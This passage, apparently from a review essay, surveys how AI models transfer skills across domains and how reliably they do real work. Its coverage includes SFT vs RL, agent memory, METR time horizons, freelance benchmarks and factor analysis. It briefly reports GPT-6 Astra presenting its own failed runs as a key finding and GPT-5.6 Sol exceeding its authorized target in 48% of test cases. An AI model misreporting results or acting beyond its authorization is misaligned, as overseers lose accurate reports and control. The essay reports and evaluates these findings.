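The paper prints 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

Supervised training seems to have badly damaged performance on tasks other than reasoning. Nearly all of its apparent help with other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored over 65. On the other three reasoning benchmarks, the average rose only from 36.6 to 37.5 after supervised training, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern among more than 20 published models.

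They also proposed a Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is very small. Another supervised copy, trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning, scored lower on other reasoning tasks than the reinforcement-trained copy. Yet its index for those tasks was 741.5, compared with 79.6, because it had barely improved at mathematics.

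Later experiments weakened the case for reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the supervised result with one pass through about 20,000 mathematics examples, then continued to eight passes. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting point. The model's score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Huan and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see this recovery.

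Ren and colleagues found transfer even from Countdown, a toy arithmetic game. Training a model to imitate long Countdown solutions raised its science score to 53.0% and its coding score to 43.8%. The model probably learned the solutions' habits of checking and backing out of dead ends, whereas weaker models mostly learned to write longer responses. Some of the transfer was unwelcome, because models trained on long mathematical reasoning became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes.

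Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another imbalance. Reinforcement learning typically lets a model learn from several attempts at each problem (eight in their setup), while supervised training often uses one correct solution. They gave each method about 138,000 attempts, and the supervised copy of the model imitated wrong attempts as well as correct ones. It then did about as well as the reinforcement-trained copy on reasoning tests outside mathematics, and it did better when the attempts came from a mixture of sources. However, 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation can evidently pass on skills that transfer, but in this case a model had first learned most of them through reinforcement learning.

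For models that also handle images, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the two methods' transfer results were usually within 2% of each other. The amount and quality of training data, and the length of training, seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

Some of the apparent transfer is probably better formatting. Hou and colleagues' original model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 10%, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to 45.7%. Several copies trained with supervised learning scored around 1%. Scores so far below chance suggest that the grading program couldn't find an answer in the expected form. Researchers could check this by teaching every copy the answer format before the experiment.

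### Which subjects help which

Transfer also depends on which subject is trained and which is tested. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems in a single subject (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles). Accuracy in mathematics rose by 26 percentage points after training on mathematics, 24 after logic, 21 after science and 18 after puzzles. Accuracy in logic rose by 77 points after training on logic, but by no more than 13 after training on any other subject. Accuracy on puzzles rose by 27 points after training on puzzles and by less than 4 after training on any other subject.

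Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen so much mathematics in pre-training that almost any practice at reasoning brought out its mathematical ability. Their science results are harder to interpret. Training on mathematics raised the science score from 10.7% to 19.6%, but the test has four options per question, so even the higher score is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Their experiments with two subjects show both forward and backward transfer. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Training on mathematics before science raised the score to 40.8%, a forward transfer of 2.5 points. Training on mathematics after science lowered it from 38.3% to 25.4%, a backward transfer of −12.9 points.

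In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks. They fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles only. Before and after this training, they gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard mathematics problems. It solved 16% before and 36% after. Of the 20-point gain, 7 points came from imitating puzzle solutions, 6 from reinforcement learning, and 7 from a reward for unusual correct solutions. Without that reward, reinforcement learning made the model suggest tentative ideas 70% less often and backtrack 80% less often. Maniparambil and colleagues think the model became better at searching and checking, using mathematics it already knew.

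Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested many developers' belief that training on computer code improves reasoning in general. They compared two models pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), one with standalone programs in its corpus and one with those programs replaced by more of everything else. The model trained with the programs was much better at coding but scored 14.4% lower in mathematics, mostly because it did worse on hard problems. The replacement text included extra mathematics, so the experiment shows that code is a poor use of a fixed number of training tokens if the goal is mathematics. It does not show that code itself harms mathematical performance.

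Zhao and colleagues think the benefit found in earlier studies came from explanations, because those studies counted pages that mix code with explanations as code. Mathematics raised scores on competition programming problems from the website Codeforces by 37%, but lowered scores on a test of reasoning about what code does by 17%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports a similarly mixed pattern for common sense. Small models pre-trained on a higher share of code gave worse answers about physical situations and somewhat better ones about social situations.

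### Agents that remember earlier tasks

All these experiments change a model's weights. The weights of a deployed system usually stay fixed, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Anything such a system carries from one task to the next has to be in saved text, such as notes, files or the conversation history.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this saved text helps in six kinds of work. One task consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Its tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that works this out can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes false.

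The control is the same system with its memory wiped before every question. Gain is the improvement over this control, as a share of the improvement that was possible. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, achieved 25.4%. Dedicated memory systems mostly did worse than keeping the full history, and the most expensive one achieved 8.6%. When GPT-5.4 kept its full history, nearly all its gain came from seeing the same version of a task repeatedly, and almost none remained when the version changed, which is closer to practice than to transfer. Similarly, *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with a memory that solved 9 of 97 tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth, but the tasks were the same each time.

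In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents had 30 minutes for each of a series of related but different machine-learning problems. Each agent worked through the series once with access to its earlier work and once without. The table shows the average benefit of this access, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is higher if the agent finds good solutions earlier.

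| Agent's model | Head start | Final gain | Speed of finding good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +3.0 |

Memory made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. After a quarter of the time, the agents with memory led those without it by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. They led mainly because they found a first working solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues controlled for the timing and quality of that first solution, memory made every agent's search slightly worse. Most comparisons use a single pair of runs, so the small differences may be noise.

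In one series, Qin and colleagues also gave agents notes from an unrelated series to test whether the content of the notes mattered. For three of the four agents, the first solution scored 2.6 to 5.9 points higher with relevant notes than with irrelevant ones, but relevant notes did not consistently improve the final result. Agents sometimes applied an old lesson too rigidly or replaced a good solution with a worse one.

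Training may help models use what they learned on earlier tasks. *No Reset* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks, in which a model can draw on what it learned earlier in the sequence. On formal physics problems from an unfamiliar memory test, this training raised the model's success rate from 35% to 55%, while training on single tasks lowered it to 25%. Using experience thus seems to be a skill that can itself transfer.

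### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge of the domain

*ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, argued that current models' reasoning is tied to what they know in a way that human reasoning is not. It pointed out that the models' successes in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2 came in areas with plenty of training material and a reliable way to check answers. If this is right, a model can transfer its reasoning only to domains it already knows.

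The best evidence on transfer comes from an experiment on models small enough for the researchers to generate all the training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, created arithmetic problems in which the same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They pre-trained models mostly on one setting, then trained them on both with reinforcement learning. The models could not carry their skill over to the second setting when it made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data. When it made up 1%, they could solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting, although the pre-training examples from it had only two.

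Some knowledge was therefore necessary, but only a little. This fits the puzzle experiments, where practice at reasoning helped with mathematics the model had already been trained on.

The proofs of autumn 2026 don't contradict ARC Prize either, because mathematics is one of the areas it named. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to reconcile with its argument, unless practice on similar games explains them, which nobody has shown. Models still seem to need some familiarity with a domain's basic elements, but the stronger claim that they can reason only where their training data is extensive now looks doubtful.

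ARC Prize's contrast may also overstate how well people transfer what they learn. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students found this unaided. About 30% did after reading a story about a general who splits his army to attack a fortress along several roads, and about 75% did once they were told the story might help. Many had the knowledge they needed but did not notice that it applied, much like some of Qin and colleagues' agents.

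Reviews by Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and others have found that brain training, chess lessons and music lessons have little or no benefit for unrelated abilities when the comparison group did something equally engaging. A machine that shows no transfer between distant subjects may therefore be no worse than people in this respect.

### Transfer during pre-training

Before-and-after experiments may also miss transfer that happened before they began. By the time researchers fine-tune a model, it has already been trained on trillions of words, and learning from one kind of text may have helped it with many others. Every copy in the experiment has this benefit, so the comparison shows only what fine-tuning adds.

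In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer in pre-training. They generated sequences of grids in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours, with a different random rule for each sequence. A model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. They trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids, which contain no language, before pre-training them on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

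These models learned up to 1.6 times as fast as models that skipped the patterns, even counting the extra training. Their final perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was up to 6% lower. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also reports that abstract data helped with language, code and mathematics, and that the benefits lasted through later fine-tuning. Distant transfer can evidently happen during pre-training, although the effect on reasoning was smaller. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

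A clean test of whether learning task A helps with task B would need complete knowledge of the training data, because otherwise task B may not be new. It would also need a control that gets the same amount of training on something unrelated to task A. Researchers would have to decide in advance how far apart the two tasks are, or they could call any success far transfer and blame any failure on the distance between the tasks. Bieger and colleagues suggest calculating this distance from measurable properties of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues could specify it exactly by changing the number of operations or the story's setting.

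Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a frontier model. Even if they could see its training data, a proper control would require pre-training a second model without task A, at enormous cost. They can compare an agent with and without its memory. Qin and colleagues did this after renaming well-known datasets so that the agents would not recognize them. This comparison measures transfer through saved text, but not transfer between subjects within the model's weights. Controlled experiments are easier on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones, since Ren and colleagues found that the same training data produced broad transfer in strong models and little or none in weak ones.

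## Reliability: repeated trials and real work

Most of the scores so far are averages, such as the share of questions a system answered correctly or games it completed. An average doesn't show whether the system would succeed again on the same task. Someone who checks every output can tolerate that uncertainty, but it becomes a serious problem when the system works unsupervised.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

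Suppose two systems each succeed in 90% of their attempts at 100 office tasks. The steady system always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten. The erratic system can do all 100 but has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any attempt. Their average scores are identical, so testers have to repeat each task to tell them apart. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in at least one of k tries, and *pass^k* is the share on which it succeeds in all k. With eight tries per task, the results would be:

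| System | Average success | At least one success in 8 tries | Success in all 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power, which assumes that the attempts are independent. To have a 90% chance of completing a task eight times in a row, the erratic system would need to succeed in 98.7% of attempts.

Which system is more useful depends on how easily somebody can recognize a failure. An employer could give a person the ten tasks the steady system can't do and let the system do the rest alone. The erratic system is better when checking is easy, because the user can discard failures and try again. In formal mathematics, for example, a program can check each proof, so failed attempts hardly matter. But trying again doesn't help if an agent has already refunded the wrong customer.

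Real systems fall between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, runs each task in its software test suite six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take human experts 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%, but it would succeed at least once in six tries on about 66% of tasks and every time on about 34%.

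### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned these into twelve measures:

| Dimension | Question | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
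| Robustness | Does it cope with slightly different conditions? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

The consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task can be measured as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeed. An agent that succeeds in three of five tries scores 0.04, and one that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy.

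One measure of robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy. If rewording the instructions lowers the agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, its robustness to rewording is 0.75.

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which means telling the tasks an agent will fail from those it will complete. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for discrimination. The Brier score reflects both because it is based on the squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result.

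Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately, because an average could hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated airline. Each model tried every task five times under ordinary conditions. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each instruction and, in separate runs, made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

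Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over those two years, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. They generally used similar types of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

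Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models, while discrimination on GAIA stagnated or got worse. Recent models' stated confidence is thus closer to their overall success rate, but it doesn't reliably distinguish the tasks they fail from the ones they complete. This limits how far a company could rely on an agent to hand difficult cases to a person.

Consistency may have improved slowly partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues measure it. If a new model succeeds half the time on a task that its predecessor always failed, accuracy rises from 0% to 50% but consistency falls from 1 to 0, even though few users would consider the new model worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that some models are more consistent on hard tasks because they fail them every time. The consistency measure can't explain the sensitivity to rewording or the weak discrimination, though.

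The tests were also small. The newest models in them were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't show whether the GPT-6 generation is more reliable. Errors in benchmarks can distort the results too. For example, an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the airline test's original 50 tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately unless accuracy is near perfect, and that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. They are replying to the objection that a sufficiently capable system would be reliable anyway. The objection does get stronger as scores rise. With independent tries, a system that averages 90% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%, but at 99% the range narrows to between 92% and 99%. That range applies to repeating the same task under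 the same conditions, and errors still add up over a long job. At 99% per step, only 37% of 100-step jobs would be free of errors.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure describes how reliability declines as tasks get longer. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures task length by the time a human expert needs, and the model may work much faster.

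To find the horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. One way to write it is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

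A model's time horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through those two points would put the 90% horizon at about 7 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. The 99% figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

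The 50% horizons have grown very quickly. The table gives estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, and a later one for Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
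| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because too few of the tasks are hard enough for the models. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Changing the set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The statistical method also matters. In March, METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

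METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly …* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

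A horizon of a week would not mean a model can replace an employee for a week. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, like freelancers or recent hires, but an employee who knows the codebase would often be faster. The original tasks are also well specified, and a program can grade them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

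### Freelance projects and office work

Some researchers therefore give AI systems work that clients have already paid professionals to do. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's version and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

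The best system automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase probably came from the newer models' better harness. They could operate more than 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticized the work and sent it back for revision.

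The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.3%. One project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to notice this, which current agents do poorly.

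OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

Both benchmarks measure whether AI work is as good as a professional's, so the difference in results must come largely from the choice of tasks. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many freelance projects require graphical software. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) say the tasks in both are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

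Another version of the test, GDPval-AA v2, rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5. Elo ratings predict how often one competitor beats another, so this figure helps rank models but doesn't show how often a client would accept their work.

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

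In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A worker who publishes such a mistake as a result does more damage than one who notices it and loses an afternoon.

Epoch dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. An occasional bad chart is acceptable, presumably because a person can see at a glance that it is wrong.

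In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that, in November, all six models tested still fell short of the standard for Epoch's employees. The six included two of the newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities.

### Where work results and test scores differ

GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely with the type of test. In the OpenAI figures that AGI Society lists, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business workflows.

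*Agents' Last Exam* (Clauday, 2026) reports that the best setup in June 2026 used GPT-5.5 and passed 26.2% of the tasks. Astra's later score of 59.3% suggests rapid progress, but the two figures may not be directly comparable, because a developer can choose a different harness or scoring rule for its own announcement.

Scores are lower still on GDPx, a benchmark by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that has 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. They chose fields where the most capable models should be most valuable, and they consider the benchmark's difficulty a strength because it leaves room to compare future models.

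Their scores also include refusals. Some models decline certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment because of safety restrictions. A refusal is a failure for a customer who needs the work done, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could have done it. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those fields.

A high test score and a low acceptance rate can both be accurate, because a piece of work often has to meet many requirements at once. If an animation has 20 requirements and the system meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. The system would score 95% if each requirement were graded separately, but a client who required all 20 would reject almost two-thirds of its animations.

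Real work and tests agree better on which models are ahead. Newer models generally beat older ones on both, and even the Remote Labor Index's flawed AI judge ranked models in nearly the same order as people did. On both, models also seem weaker at tasks that call for judgement. The models Epoch tested did better at coding and data analysis than at learning a style from examples. METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

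Time horizons do not carry over well to freelance work, however. On METR's software tasks, models succeed less often as the time a human would need increases, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate stays flat or even rises slightly. Models still cannot do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, though they can finish some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore measures how well a model handles long tasks in the fields METR tests, not the length of work that AI can do in general.

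### Reliability over millions of miles

Reliability in driving is more naturally measured by miles than by tasks, because a driver can fail on any mile. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares its cars with human drivers this way. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

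The comparison for injury crashes is fairly solid because it covers 270 million miles. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have 1,080 over that distance, and 82% fewer would be about 194. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, although differences between the roads Waymo uses and those in the human data could explain some of it.

The same distance is too short for firm conclusions about deaths. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three over that distance. Even 270 million miles without a death would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 90 million miles, which is close to the human average.

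This also affects how to interpret a perfect record in a safety test. OpenAI reports that in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of cases. A hundred runs without a violation would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which might be far too high for an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day.

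Rates per mile also give most weight to the most common situations. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars were doing. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still handle a rare situation badly, because rare situations barely affect its average.

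Several cars entered the closure, which suggests a shared fault. Human drivers make different mistakes, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same one. Any AI system with many copies carries this risk. If a thousand accountants each misread one new tax rule in a hundred, their clients will be affected by different errors, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all misread the same rule on the same day.

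### Whether errors count against intelligence

People make mistakes too, and nobody considers a good mathematician unintelligent for an occasional slip in arithmetic. One could therefore argue that a single success proves a system has an ability, and that its failures only make it less useful. On this view, pass@k is the better measure of intelligence and pass^k the better measure of usefulness.

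Counting a question as solved if any one of several attempts is correct is too generous when a guess can succeed. Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 90% chance of answering it correctly at least once in eight tries. A single success is much better evidence when luck is an unlikely explanation, as with a long mathematical proof.

Systematic errors are better evidence about an agent's intelligence than random slips. An agent that can act on "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" has probably relied on the wording and not fully understood the request. Astra's misreading of its own pilot experiment likewise counts against its ability to monitor its work. Burnell and colleagues include that ability in intelligence, under metacognition. Differences between runs in cost or in the order of actions are much weaker evidence about intelligence. They make an agent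 harder to budget for and audit, but Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied behaviour can be an advantage in a tool for brainstorming.

Whether unreliability counts against a system also depends on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's economic definition, it counts directly, because an employer who can't trust the output has to pay somebody to check it. Under Chollet's definition, it counts only if it lowers the skill level the system reaches.

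Comparing models' reliability fairly with people's would require a human baseline, and there is little evidence for setting one. Rabanser and colleagues compare models with one another. METR calculates the length of most tasks from successful human attempts only, so professionals' failures don't directly affect a model's horizon. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suggests that, by the time of Opus 4.5, models' success declined with task length at about the same rate as people's. If so, models aren't especially weak at long tasks, at least in software.

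Repeated trials are harder to run with people than with models. A person who has solved a puzzle remembers the answer, so a second attempt measures memory as well as reliability, whereas a model with fixed weights and no saved notes starts afresh each time. Testers could instead give people a series of equivalent tasks, such as eight refund requests that differ only in names and dates, and count how many people handle all eight correctly. The result would show whether 43% is poor by human standards or roughly what a company gets from its staff.

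## What statistics say: one general ability or several

If the systems that did best on one criterion also did best on all the others, there would be little point in keeping the five criteria apart. Almost any way of weighting them in a total would put the systems in the same order. Researchers can check part of this by applying factor analysis, the method behind the CHC theory of human abilities, to AI models instead of people.

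### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose five imaginary models take three tests, each scored out of 100:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 60 |

An analyst first calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Here the correlation is 0.95 between mathematics and coding, 0.56 between mathematics and reading, and 0.35 between coding and reading.

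The analyst then rescales the three tests so that their scores are equally spread out, and finds the weighted sum that captures the most variance (the differences between models). The weights are 0.65 for mathematics, 0.61 for coding and 0.45 for reading. This dimension captures 76% of the variance, and a second one, mostly reading, captures 23%. If the tests were unrelated, no dimension would capture more than a third.

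This procedure is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis in the strict sense models only what the tests share, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with those from principal component analysis. In either method, a general factor is a large dimension to which every test contributes positively. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, a 2025 paper that applies factor analysis to language models, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

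In the example, E ranks first and A last with any positive test weights. But C beats B by 46.7 to 43.3 if the tests count equally, and loses by 45 to 47.5 if reading counts double. A factor that explains three quarters of the variance therefore determines the order of models whose scores are far apart, but not necessarily the order of those with similar scores.

### Three factors or one

When people take a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in scores, as Ilić and Gignac report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Early studies disagreed about whether language models show the same pattern.

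Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors fitted the scores better than one. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, the ability to predict the next word. Comprehension explained 33% of the variance, and the three together explained 82%. The sample was very small and the fit was poor by the usual standards, although a second method that copes better with small samples produced nearly the same factors.

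Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting the next word (−0.50). A single ability seems unlikely to produce both results.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample of 591 models, left after they removed near-copies from 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors taken from CHC, but the four-factor model gave no interpretable result. The best model they found had the general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

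The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement. The 2023 study included four tests of next-word prediction. Ilić and Gignac used 12 tests, none of them on next-word prediction, so they couldn't have found a factor for it. Their tests also overlapped heavily. Three of them, on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with one another.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied only base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training. They extracted one dimension for general ability, a second for reasoning and a third for programming. Within a family of models, scores on each dimension rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

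### Analyses from 2025 and 2026

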